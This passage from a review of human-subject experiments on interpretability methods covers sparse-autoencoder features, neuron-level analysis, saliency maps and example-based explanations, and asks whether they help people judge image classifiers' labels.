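The scores are not comparable with those from 2021 either, because Fel and colleagues placed the squares differently. In a pilot with 42 people, they put the square that lowered the activation less where it kept the activation highest, which was often on the background. Participants without reference images were right 83% of the time. In the main experiment, that square covered another object or a different part of the same object.

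### Reading features from real images

Much of the recent work uses real images again. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on two vision models: CLIP, which had learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which had learned from images alone. They looked at the images that activated each feature most.

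One feature in CLIP responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The most similar feature found in DINOv2 also responded to pictures of Brazil, but the photographs that activated it most were of lamps, so someone who had seen only the Brazilian pictures would have given it the wrong name.

Stevens and colleagues then test their interpretation by changing the network's activations. If a feature seems to detect a marking on a bird, they suppress that feature and see whether the predicted species changes as expected. A person still forms the idea by looking at photographs, but the intervention tests whether the marking affects the prediction. This separates causes from coincidences more directly than synthetic images do. It requires access to the network, so a developer could use it but a Merlin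 user could not.

### Labels written by language models

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that asking people about all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. To avoid such costs, researchers increasingly use language models to describe units and to check the descriptions. Steven Bills and colleagues introduced the usual procedure for units inside language models in 2023.

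*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) adapted this kind of experiment to sparse autoencoders in vision. Their program divides each image into 16 patches, and a captioning model describes the textures, shapes and colours in each patch. The program then finds the ten images that activate a feature most. A language model receives the captions for five of these images, with each patch's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and suggests what the feature detects, such as "branches".

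A language model then acts as the participant in forward simulation. It receives the suggested description, along with captions for the other five images and five random ones, and predicts the feature's activation on every patch. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For instance, if the actual activations of four patches are 0, 0, 8 and 10 and the model predicts 0, 2, 6 and 10, the correlation is 0.96.

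The procedure turns a set of images into a word or phrase that anyone can read, but the score measures how well a language model can use the description. To compare the model with people, Chiaburu and colleagues ran a small survey about two features. Most people identified them as branches and water, as the language model had, but people were fairly poor at predicting where the features would be active. Their average scores were 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the model.

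Across 14 images from the survey, the model's scores correlated with the people's scores at 0.62. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the automated score reflects human judgement. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be anything from slight to strong. Two features are also too few to represent the thousands in a sparse autoencoder.

### Disagreement between metrics

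Chiaburu and colleagues also compared this score with the standard metrics for sparse autoencoders. They calculated each metric for 27 combinations of three types of autoencoder, three vision models and three sets of images. All the autoencoders reconstructed the vision models' activations closely, with *R*² (the share of the variation they reproduced) between 0.89 and 0.99, but the average description score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a layer's activations closely without producing features that are easy to describe.

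The metrics meant to measure interpretability also ranked the autoencoders differently. The monosemanticity score, for example, is based on how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. The combination with the highest monosemanticity score (0.106) had a description score of only 0.16, while the one with the highest description score (0.43) had one of the lowest monosemanticity scores (0.001).

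Some results also contradict the theory behind sparse autoencoders, according to which an autoencoder should represent an input with a few active features, each pointing in a clearly different direction in the network's activation space. In these experiments, the autoencoders with the fewest active features had some of the most similar feature directions.

A feature with a low description score may still be easy to understand, because the language model is given captions instead of images. If the caption leaves out a subtle texture, neither the description nor the prediction can include it. Chiaburu and colleagues found that many of the descriptions used rather generic words. The score does depend on the images' content, though, since it fell from 0.35 to about zero when they shuffled the captions.

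None of these metrics can therefore replace a test with people. The survey by Chiaburu and colleagues compared people only with the description score, so it cannot show which other metrics, if any, would identify the features people understand best.

### Whether a unit has one job

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because some units seemed to respond to unrelated things. One unit in GoogLeNet, for example, responds to both cats and cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons has to represent several unrelated concepts in each neuron. If so, no set of nine images could neatly explain such a unit.

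Several researchers challenged this view in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* the working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

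The argument applies directly to the experiments above, which also used GoogLeNet. Cammarata thinks researchers misread the evidence from this network. In this account, flaws in its design overloaded the later layers, and weak tools for studying them made the problem look worse. When Cammarata first studied the last layer, almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. After later improvements to the design, with the same network size and training data, 99–100% of them were.

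This seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, but the two results come from different kinds of test. The 2023 study drew units from layers throughout each network and asked crowdworkers to make predictions from a fixed set of images. Cammarata's figures for GoogLeNet concern one layer and reflect what a specialist can interpret after studying the network for months. A neuron could have a single function that only a specialist can identify.

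Natural exemplars and feature visualisations show what activates a neuron, but not how the neuron affects the rest of the network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examined both activations and effects, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

One neuron in a language model adds the name "John" to the output both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. From the inputs alone, the neuron seems to respond to two unrelated subjects, and an automated description of what activates it does not mention "John". Top-activating examples can therefore make a neuron's role seem less consistent than it is.

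In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected single neurons for practical tasks with a simple similarity search or an AI agent, which used the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions and information about what the neuron adds to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models. The top-activating passages were useful here, but the specialists and AI agents who used them also had other information.

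Even if each neuron has one job, a single output can depend on many of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the less active neurons in a language model. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model selects parts of each layer to use, and these contain 4,096 neurons per layer. When the researchers kept only the strongest 320 of them, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

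Their figures came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 other models or variants, allowing the same rise in error. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number of neurons needed for each token grew about twentyfold. Explaining one predicted word through its neurons would require understanding hundreds of them in every layer and how they combine.

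## Experiments on judging whether a prediction is correct

In the experiments below, people either predicted what a classifier would do or decided whether its label was right, usually with the help of saliency maps or similar training images. People judged labels of everyday objects slightly more accurately with similar images than with saliency maps. For dog breeds and birds, similar images from the predicted class tended to make people accept wrong labels as well as right ones. Most of the classifiers were convolutional networks with architectures from 2014 and 2015.

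### Saliency maps added to examples

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether saliency maps help people predict a network's output. Their network detected 20 kinds of object, and 64 people with technical backgrounds predicted whether it would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each new photograph, they saw 12 similar training photographs and the network's output for each. The network had correctly detected the animal in six, missed it in three and wrongly detected it in the other three. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these 12 photographs, but never for the new one.

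People who saw the saliency maps were right 60.7% of the time, and people who didn't were right 55.1% of the time (p = .045), a difference of less than one question in 14. Half of each group also saw the network's numerical scores, which made no significant difference.

Both results are worse than they look, because anyone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four. Participants did not know this and mostly assumed that the network would be right. They predicted that it would be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in only 43%. As a result, they predicted 79% of its correct detections but only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses.

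Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to, and the maps changed their answers. With maps, 84% of the features they named were ones a map can highlight, such as legs or the animal's outline, compared with 55% without maps. They mentioned colour and background less often when they had maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a map cannot highlight the lighting or contrast of a whole photograph, and that someone who learns that legs matter still doesn't know how far the score would fall without them. Maps for animals the network missed were even less useful, because they highlighted very little.

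Everyone in this experiment saw 12 similar photographs with known outcomes, so it tested maps only as an addition to examples. The results are also discouraging for examples, since people who saw them without maps did little better than chance. However, the task was hard because the researchers had avoided photographs with high scores, which people in their pilot studies had predicted easily.

### An ideal saliency map

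People might get little from a saliency map because the map itself is poor. To check this, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, included artificial maps designed to reveal the answer. The 43 participants had some experience of machine learning, and each did two tasks.

In the first task, participants chose which of two networks was more likely to be right about a photograph. Both networks were supposed to detect buses and trains, but one was trained on a dataset in which cars, vans and trucks were mislabelled. In the second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a network's answer. Participants could study 32 worked examples for each task.

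One group saw no maps. The other six saw Grad-CAM maps, SmoothGrad maps (averages of gradient maps for slightly noisy copies of the photograph) or the ideal maps, either only in the worked examples or also in the questions. In the first task, the ideal map highlighted a vehicle or a rectangular area when a network detected a bus or train, and some other object when it did not. Comparing the two networks' ideal maps therefore always revealed the correct answer.

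People who had the ideal maps throughout were right 75.6% of the time in the first task, compared with 67.8% for people without maps (p = .25). In the blurring task, the figures were 68.1% and 56.9% (p = .17). None of the six groups with maps differed significantly from the group without them in either task. The group with SmoothGrad maps throughout was right only 48.9% of the time in the first task, but its difference from the group without maps narrowly missed the significance threshold, which Im and colleagues had made stricter to allow for several comparisons.

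With about six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a large benefit. The published margins of error imply that the effect of the ideal maps on accuracy in the first task could be anywhere from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 21. That range is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if every answer came from a different person.

Participants' descriptions of the networks suggest that the maps affected their understanding. Five of the 12 people with ideal maps mentioned that one network confused cars with buses and trains, compared with one of the six without maps. In the blurring task, five of the six people without maps noticed that a network that had found no bus or train did not change its answer after blurring. Only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps noticed this, so the maps seem to have distracted people from a simple pattern.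 The ideal maps gave away the answer, but they were of little use to people who hadn't worked out how to read them. People interpreted these maps in very different ways, although the researchers had drawn them according to two or three simple rules.

### Three neighbours or a heatmap

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared saliency maps with similar cases. Of 320 lay participants recruited online, 161 judged labels for the everyday objects and animals in ImageNet and 159 judged labels for 120 breeds of dog. The classifier, ResNet-34, labels 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Participants saw a photograph, the predicted label and the network's confidence, then answered yes or no to whether the label was right.

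Each participant belonged to one of five groups for the whole experiment:

- confidence only
- a Grad-CAM map
- an Extremal Perturbation map, which marks the small areas of the photograph that produce the highest score for the class
- a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most prominent object and does not use the classifier at all
- the three training images of the predicted class that were closest to the photograph, by straight-line distance in the last convolutional layer

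The network had labelled one third of the test photographs correctly and one third wrongly. The last third were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had changed the pixels very slightly to make the network give a wrong label.

In the table, the overall scores cover all three types. The other columns cover only the unaltered photographs. All figures are percentages.

| Participants saw | ImageNet: overall | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Dogs: overall | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
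|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 85.6 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 89.1 | 59.4 | 60.6 | 77.9 | 39.5 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 86.7 | 60.3 | 56.7 | 79.0 | 32.5 |
| Prominent object | 72.1 | 83.8 | 60.4 | 61.7 | 71.2 | 46.2 |
| Three neighbours | 76.1 | 89.3 | 63.3 | 57.2 | 79.6 | 33.0 |

On ImageNet, the neighbours gave the best results, helping people both to accept right labels and to reject wrong ones. When the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, for example, the nearest lorikeets had different colours from the bird in the photograph, a mismatch anyone could see. The neighbours' advantage was statistically significant over Grad-CAM and over the map of the prominent object, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report a significant advantage over confidence alone.

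Grad-CAM did no better than the map made without the classifier. A heatmap usually marks the main object whether the label is right or wrong, and people can find that object themselves.

Researchers often score saliency maps automatically, by checking whether the marked area matches a box that people have drawn around the object. These scores had almost no correlation with how well people judged whether a label was correct. The highest was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and most were close to zero. People often judged a label correctly even when the map missed the object.

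On dogs, people did significantly worse when shown neighbours or Extremal Perturbation maps than when shown confidence alone. The neighbours made them accept more labels, both correct and incorrect. When the network confuses two similar breeds, the nearest images of the wrong breed look almost the same as the dog in the photo, and most people don't know which small difference to look for. Two thirds of the labels in the test were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have scored 67%, more than any group did on dogs.

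### Why the dog result reverses on ordinary photographs

Photographs that fool the network are much rarer in ordinary use than they were in this test. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimated how people would do on a natural mix, leaving out the adversarial photographs. They had divided the unaltered photographs into six groups of equal size according to whether the label was right and whether the photograph was easy, medium or hard. An easy photograph was one that the network labelled correctly with high confidence or wrongly with low confidence. Hard photographs were the reverse, and medium ones had a confidence of 40–60%. The estimate is

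accuracy = sum over the six groups of (share of the natural mix × accuracy in the group)

Easy photographs with correct labels account for most of the estimate for dogs. They made up one sixth of the unaltered photographs in the experiment but 71% of the natural mix. People accepted 97.5% of these labels with neighbours and 86.7% with confidence alone. This group therefore adds 0.709 × 97.5 = 69.1 percentage points to the estimate for neighbours and 0.709 × 86.7 = 61.5 to the estimate for confidence alone. That gain is larger than the loss from showing neighbours when labels are wrong, so the totals are 82.9% with neighbours and about 76% with confidence alone.

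So in both calculations, the neighbours made people more willing to accept a label. This lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong and raises it when most are right.

Nguyen and colleagues also report a score of 81.1% for the AI alone, using a rule that accepts a label if the network's confidence is at least 50% and rejects it otherwise. This score is not directly comparable with that of people shown neighbours, which is nearly 2 points higher, because the two cover different photographs. The rule's score includes photographs with confidences of 30–40% and 60–80%, which the experiment left out.

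On the photographs covered by the experiment, the rule is right about all the easy ones, which make up 74% of the natural mix, and more than half of the medium ones, which make up another 20%, so its accuracy is at least 84%. Accepting every label would score about 83%, judging by the published figures. People who saw the nearest neighbours did better than people who saw only the model's confidence, but probably no better than a simple rule applied without human judgement.

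On ImageNet, people contributed more. Their estimated accuracy in the natural mix is 84.8% with confidence alone and about 89% with the best explanations. The rule's reported accuracy is 80.8%, though it would be about 84% on the photographs in the experiment. Neighbours and the best heatmaps were about equally good in the natural mix, so the neighbours' lead in the original test also depended on its high proportion of wrong labels.

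### Sample images that every group saw

Before each question, every participant read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three random training images from that class, all of which the network had labelled correctly with at least 90% confidence. The confidence-only and heatmap groups therefore also saw examples before judging each label.

The experiment tests whether people who have just seen three ordinary examples of a class do better with a heatmap, with three more images that resemble the photograph, or with no further help. Because everyone sees the ordinary examples, it does not compare having examples with having none. The three similar images raised the overall score by 3.6 percentage points on ImageNet and lowered it by 4.5 on dogs.

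The comparison between neighbours and heatmaps is still fair, because both groups had the same introduction. But we can't tell from it how much neighbours would help someone whose app displays only a name and a percentage. Neighbours might help that person more, since any picture of a lorikeet is useful to someone who has never seen one.

The random images may also have been better than the neighbours for judging dogs. Three random members of a breed give some idea of what the breed usually looks like, whereas the three nearest show only that some members look like the dog in question.

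### Machine-learning experts

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps.

Lay participants had scored 76.1% and 72.6% with the same explanations, so there is no sign that expertise in machine learning made either kind easier to use. This fits the experiments on single units, where specialists also did about as well as lay people. However, the groups of experts were tiny, and the gap of almost 9 points between them has a margin of error of about 11 points in either direction. No experts judged labels from confidence alone, so it is unclear whether the neighbours helped the experts or the heatmaps misled them.

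### Classifiers that match patches

In the 2021 experiment, a separate program fetched the neighbours after the network had chosen its label, and nothing showed which parts of them mattered. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers that use matching parts to choose the label and then show those parts to the user. They work in four steps:

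1. The program compares the new photograph with all the training photographs, using activations from a late layer averaged over the whole image, and keeps the 50 closest.
2. It divides the photographs into grids of 49 patches and looks for patches in the new photograph that match patches in each of the 50.
3. It scores each of the 50 on its five best pairs of patches and puts them in a new order.
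4. It takes the most common label among the top 20 as its prediction, and that label's share of the 20 as its confidence.

If 12 of the top 20 photographs are House Wrens, the program predicts "House Wren" with 60% confidence. The user sees up to five of those House Wrens, with boxes connecting five patches in each to patches in the new photograph.

The two versions of the program find matches differently. EMD-Corr uses the earth mover's distance, which treats the patches of one photograph as piles of earth and those of the other as holes, and finds the way to fill the holes that takes the least work. Patches that seem important count as larger piles or holes, and moving earth between dissimilar patches takes more work. EMD-Corr takes the five pairs with the most earth moved between them as the best matches. CHM-Corr matches every patch using a separate network trained to find corresponding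 points in two pictures. It then discards the patches that seem unimportant and keeps the five most similar pairs.

In one case, a plain nearest-neighbour classifier labelled an ibex as a parachute because both photographs showed clouds in a blue sky. CHM-Corr matched mostly parts of the animal and labelled it correctly. But it did not always choose the patches a birder would. When the researchers made it compare five standard parts of a bird, such as the beak and tail, its accuracy on bird photographs fell from 83.3% to 81.5%.

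The boxes are part of the calculation, so they reflect it more faithfully than boxes added afterwards. But they don't show the first step, which selects the 50 photographs by comparing whole images.

### Boxes on birds and everyday objects

The experiment with people had 709 lay participants, about 60 for each combination of display and photograph type. Each display included the label and the confidence, and the label was wrong for half of the photographs in each test set. The bird photographs covered 200 species. Some percentages in the table are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

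| Classifier and display | Birds: right labels accepted | Birds: wrong labels rejected | Birds: overall | ImageNet: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 90 | 41 | 65.5 | 81.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier, plain neighbours | 96 | 33 | 64.8 | 75.8 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 93 | 35 | 64.1 | 77.7 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 85 | 50 | 67.6 | 78.9 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 93 | 39 | 65.7 | 77.6 |
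| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 86 | 53 | 69.7 | 77.2 |

On birds, people shown plain neighbours rejected 33% of wrong labels, fewer than people shown no explanation, while people shown CHM-Corr's boxes rejected 53%. The three groups judged the output of three different classifiers, which made different mistakes on different photographs, so these figures don't establish that plain neighbours mislead people or that boxes protect them. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a wrong label only when many training photographs of the wrong species resemble the new one. Its mistakes therefore come with convincing pictures, and may be harder to spot than ResNet-50's mistakes whatever explanation people see.

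It is better to compare groups that used the same classifier and saw the same neighbours, with or without the boxes. People rejected 53% of wrong bird labels when they saw CHM-Corr's boxes, up from 39% without them, and 50% when they saw EMD-Corr's boxes, up from 35%. In both cases they also rejected more right labels, but the overall improvement was statistically significant. This supports the idea that people use similar cases better when they can see which parts match.

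The boxes may work partly by making people suspicious. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that users lost confidence when some boxes fell on the background. Rejecting a label for that reason is sensible, but it doesn't require knowing what distinguishes the two species.

On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and people did best with no explanation. This seems to contradict the 2021 experiment, in which neighbours helped. The earlier experiment used one classifier throughout, so its comparison is more reliable on this point. The later result could mean that neighbours mislead people about familiar objects, or that ResNet-50's mistakes were easier to recognise.

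Responses to one photograph weakly suggest that neighbours can mislead people. Both ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr labelled the tow truck in it as a cab. All three participants who saw no explanation rejected the label, whereas three of the six who saw neighbours accepted it.

As in 2021, all participants saw sample images of the predicted class before each question, three for ImageNet and six for birds. "No explanation" therefore means no explanation beyond these samples.

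Nguyen and colleagues also tried letting the classifier decide whenever its confidence was high and leaving the rest to people. On ImageNet, the best such team, ResNet-50 with people who saw no explanation, scored 88.6%, compared with 86.1% for the classifier alone. On birds, the teams scored on average only 0.02 percentage points higher than the classifiers alone, because lay people improved little on the classifiers' decisions even when the classifiers were unsure.

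### Neighbours from several classes

The neighbours described so far all came from the predicted class, so they could not show a user what else the bird might be. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead took the nearest training photograph from each of the classifier's most probable classes in *PCNN*. If Merlin worked this way, a user would see one House Wren, one Marsh Wren and one bird from each of three other likely species, rather than five House Wrens.

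They first used these neighbours to correct the classifier. A second network, the comparator, estimates how likely two photographs are to show the same species. The program multiplies each class's original probability by the comparator's score for that class's neighbour. Suppose a classifier gives House Wren a probability of 72% and Marsh Wren 27%. If the comparator scores the House Wren neighbour at 0.3 and the Marsh Wren neighbour at 0.9, the products are 0.216 and 0.243, and the label changes to Marsh Wren. On the 200 bird species, this raised the accuracy of the best classifier they tested from 85.8% to 88.6%.

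Sixty lay users then judged whether labels from the improved classifier were correct. Of these, 33 saw five photographs of the predicted species, and 27 saw one photograph from each of the five most probable species. The first group was right 54.6% of the time and the second 64.6%. The second group rejected more of the wrong labels (49% compared with 22%) but accepted fewer of the correct ones (80% compared with 91%).

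This experiment changed which neighbours people saw but not how many, so it shows the value of contrast more clearly than the comparisons between classifiers did. However, users who saw five species also learned that several answers were plausible. A plain list of the five names might have had some of the same effect, but nobody tested that.

The accuracy scores again depend on how many labels are wrong. In ordinary use, this classifier would get about 11 of every 100 labels wrong. At the rates in the experiment, users who saw only the predicted species would catch two or three of those errors and reject eight correct labels. Users who saw five species would catch five or six errors but reject 18 correct labels. Their overall accuracy would be 76%, compared with 83% for users who saw one species and 89% for accepting every label. At CHM-Corr's normal error rate, its boxes would also lower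 users' accuracy on bird labels, from 84% to 81%.

The extra caution catches three more errors but causes ten more needless rejections. This may be worthwhile if the user just takes another photograph after a rejection, but it probably isn't if the user discards a correct identification.

### Steering the classifier and choosing typical cases

When a box falls on the background, a user may want the classifier to compare the bird instead. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always*, let users of CHM-Corr choose which patches of the photograph it compared and then see its new label and neighbours. The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about birds. They were right 73.6% of the time when they could choose patches and 72.7% when they could not, which was not a significant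 difference.

The extra control often falsely reassured users. When the original label was wrong and did not change after users had chosen new patches, they rejected it only 53% of the time, compared with 65% when the classifier switched to the right label. A label that stays the same after a user's test seems more trustworthy, but the classifier may be unable to tell the two species apart.

Even with training in machine learning, these participants rejected only 60% of wrong labels with the ordinary boxes. Lay participants rejected 53% in 2022, but the two experiments used different samples of photographs, so the difference is weak evidence about the value of such training.

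In 2025, Ford and Keane tested the method described earlier, which shows typical members of the predicted class instead of the closest ones. Their 98 participants judged whether labels were correct for handwritten digits in Kannada, a script the researchers expected them not to know. Half of the 36 labels were wrong, and each label came with three training images, either typical ones or nearest neighbours.

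Participants rated how correct each label seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Wrong labels averaged 2.49 with typical images and 2.83 with nearest neighbours, while right labels averaged 4.33 and 4.35 (p = .003 for the difference in effect between wrong and right labels). So the typical images made people more doubtful about wrong labels without making them noticeably more doubtful about right ones. Neither patch boxes nor neighbours from several classes had achieved this.

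The improvement was modest. People judged 70% of labels correctly with typical images and 65% with nearest neighbours, and took 12.9 seconds per label instead of 15.7. They did not rate the typical images as more helpful or trust the system more. A median image of each class makes sense for Kannada digits, which are clean, centred shapes on a plain background. The method might not work on photographs of birds, because the median of many wrens in different poses would be a blur.

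All these results depend on what people can already do without the explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures how much an explanation could improve decisions beyond that level, and applies the measure to two earlier experiments with text. Both examples and heatmaps gave people useful information they lacked when they had to spot deceptive texts, and their decisions improved. The explanations added little to what readers could see for themselves when judging whether a text was positive or negative, and decisions hardly improved. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

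## Experiments on examples alone: errors, unfamiliar subjects and perceived similarity

Nguyen and colleagues showed every participant sample images of the predicted class, so their experiments could not compare seeing examples with seeing none. Researchers in Dublin made that comparison with handwritten digits and found that examples made a classifier's mistakes seem less wrong. Later experiments used digits that participants could not read, changed which examples participants saw, or tested whether they could see the similarities that a network had measured.

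### Mistakes on familiar digits

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) reported two experiments with 349 people in total in *Play MNIST For Me!*. Their classifier was a convolutional network that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small, centred images. Participants saw a digit and the network's label for it, and rated how correct the label was. Some also saw similar training images that a twin system had retrieved, while the others saw no explanation.

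In both experiments, people who saw examples rated the network's mistakes as more correct than people who saw none did. When more than about 4% of the labels were wrong, people trusted the classifier less and described it as less correct and less reasonable. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, later reported three studies in which between 3% and 60% of the labels were wrong. These probably include the two earlier experiments, so the two papers do not provide five separate tests. Examples again made mistakes seem less incorrect, although people still recognised them as mistakes. The examples did not change how people judged correct labels and did not raise trust, which began to fall when 3% of the labels were wrong.

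It is sensible to trust a classifier less when it makes more mistakes, and people did not need examples to do so because they could read the digits themselves. An error rate of 4% is also high for MNIST, where many classifiers get more than 99% of digits right.

### Understanding or over-reliance

The higher ratings for mistakes do not necessarily show that people relied on the network too much. In the earlier example, a network labelled a 6 as a 0, and the closest training images were zeros that looked like sixes. One person may see how the network made the mistake and rate the label 2 out of 5 instead of 1, while still knowing that the digit is a 6. Another may rely on the network too much and take the zeros as evidence that the digit really is a 0.

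An average rating cannot separate these two reactions. Suppose examples raised the average rating of mistakes by 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. One rating in five might have moved from 1 to 2, with people still recognising every mistake. Or one rating in twenty might have moved from 1 to 5, which would mean that examples led people to accept 5% of the mistakes.

Kenny and colleagues asked people how correct and how reasonable each label was. If examples only helped people understand the mistakes, one would expect the labels to seem more reasonable but no more correct. People rated the mistakes as more correct, so over-reliance may be part of the explanation. However, some handwriting is ambiguous. If a scrawl could be a 6 or a 0, a person who sees several similar zeros has good reason to be less sure that the label is wrong.

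Under either interpretation, the examples did not make mistakes easier to spot. This is not surprising, because people can already read the digits, so they do not need help checking the labels. Examples could help more when people do not know the subject.

### Digits that participants could not read

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested this with Kannada digits. They recruited 96 native English speakers online and showed each one 21 MNIST digits and 21 Kannada digits, all labelled. Nine labels in each set were wrong, and every digit came with its three nearest training images. Before each set, participants saw a typical image of each digit with its name. They then rated from 1 to 5 how correct each label was and how helpful the examples were.

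| | MNIST, right labels | MNIST, wrong labels | Kannada, right labels | Kannada, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correctness | 4.80 | 2.15 | 4.26 | 3.15 |
| Share judged correctly | almost 100% | 77% | 90% | 43% |
| Average rating of helpfulness | 4.77 | 3.49 | 4.37 | 3.71 |
| Average time in seconds | 11.5 | 15.4 | 13.3 | 15.4 |

The second row counts ratings of 4 and 5 as accepting the label and ratings of 1 and 2 as rejecting it. It seems to leave out ratings of 3, so when people gave a definite rating to a wrong Kannada label, they accepted it 57% of the time. They were no slower with these labels than with wrong MNIST labels, so they did not make up for their lack of knowledge by looking longer.

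Knowing a script includes knowing which variations matter. An English reader knows that a 2 can have a loop at the bottom but not a closed loop at the top. The same reader does not know which variations matter in Kannada digits, and seeing three similar examples does not teach this.

The effect of these errors depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Ford and Keane's network was about 96% accurate on both scripts, but they chose test items so that 43% of its labels were wrong. If people judged 100 ordinary labels at the rates in the table, they would catch three of the four mistakes with MNIST digits and reject almost no correct labels, which would raise overall accuracy to nearly 99%. With Kannada digits, they would catch fewer than two mistakes and reject nearly ten correct labels, which would lower it to about 88%. People who could not read the script would therefore be more accurate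 if they accepted every label.

Ford and Keane conclude that examples helped people with correct Kannada labels but not with wrong ones. Their experiment does not support either claim, because it had no group without examples for comparison. People may have recognised 90% of the correct labels just by remembering the typical images shown at the start. The experiment does show that people with examples still missed most of the mistakes.

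Knowledge may not fully explain the gap between the scripts either. Ford and Keane had the same people judge both sets of images, and matched the sets for how much the images differed from a typical digit. But they did not test Kannada readers, who might also have found some of the Kannada digits easy to confuse.

The helpfulness ratings suggest that asking people whether an explanation helped can be misleading. People rated examples as most helpful for correct MNIST labels, where they needed them least. They also rated examples slightly higher for wrong Kannada labels than for wrong MNIST labels, although they did far worse on the Kannada ones. Ford and Keane suggest that people call an explanation helpful when the label is easy to confirm. Trust in the system did not differ between the two scripts, even though people noticed far fewer of its mistakes in Kannada.

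### Typical images of the predicted class

In the 2025 experiment described in the previous section, Ford and Keane found that people judged Kannada labels faster and more accurately with typical images of the predicted class than with the nearest ones. The method that picks these images, called feature-guided neighbour selection, works as follows:

1. For 1,000 training images in each class, the program hides different parts of the image to find the ones that matter most to the network's output.
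2. It keeps the parts that recur across many of these images.
3. It blanks out each of these parts in turn across the class, and drops the ones that make little difference to the network's confidence.
4. It groups the remaining parts into up to seven distinct regions, called masks.
5. It makes a median image of the class by taking the middle value of each pixel.
6. It compares every training image in the predicted class with the median image, counting only the pixels inside the masks, and shows the three that differ least.

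The score in the last step is the sum of the squared differences between the training image and the median image within each mask, added up over all the masks. Suppose images have only four pixels, the median image is (1, 1, 0, 0) and a single mask covers the first two pixels. A training image with values (1, 0.5, 1, 1) scores 0² + 0.5² = 0.25, and another with values (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The program ranks the first image higher because its score is lower, even though it differs more from the median image overall, since most of its differences lie outside the mask.

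This score does not depend on the new digit. A program that followed the formula exactly would therefore show the same three images for every digit it labelled as a 4, unless it first narrowed the choice to images near the new one. Three randomly chosen 4s, or the median image, might have helped as much, but the study compared these examples only with nearest neighbours.

Accuracy rose from 65% with nearest neighbours to 70% with typical images, mainly because people made fewer wrong judgements (17% rather than 21%). In the remaining cases, they were presumably undecided. Both groups rated the examples as much more helpful for right labels (about 4.4) than for wrong ones (about 3.2).

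Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .153 and p = .993). Ford and Keane argue that this may be good, because people judged labels better without placing more trust in a system whose subject they did not understand. Since half the labels were wrong, greater trust would have been a mistake.

### Boxes around the matching parts

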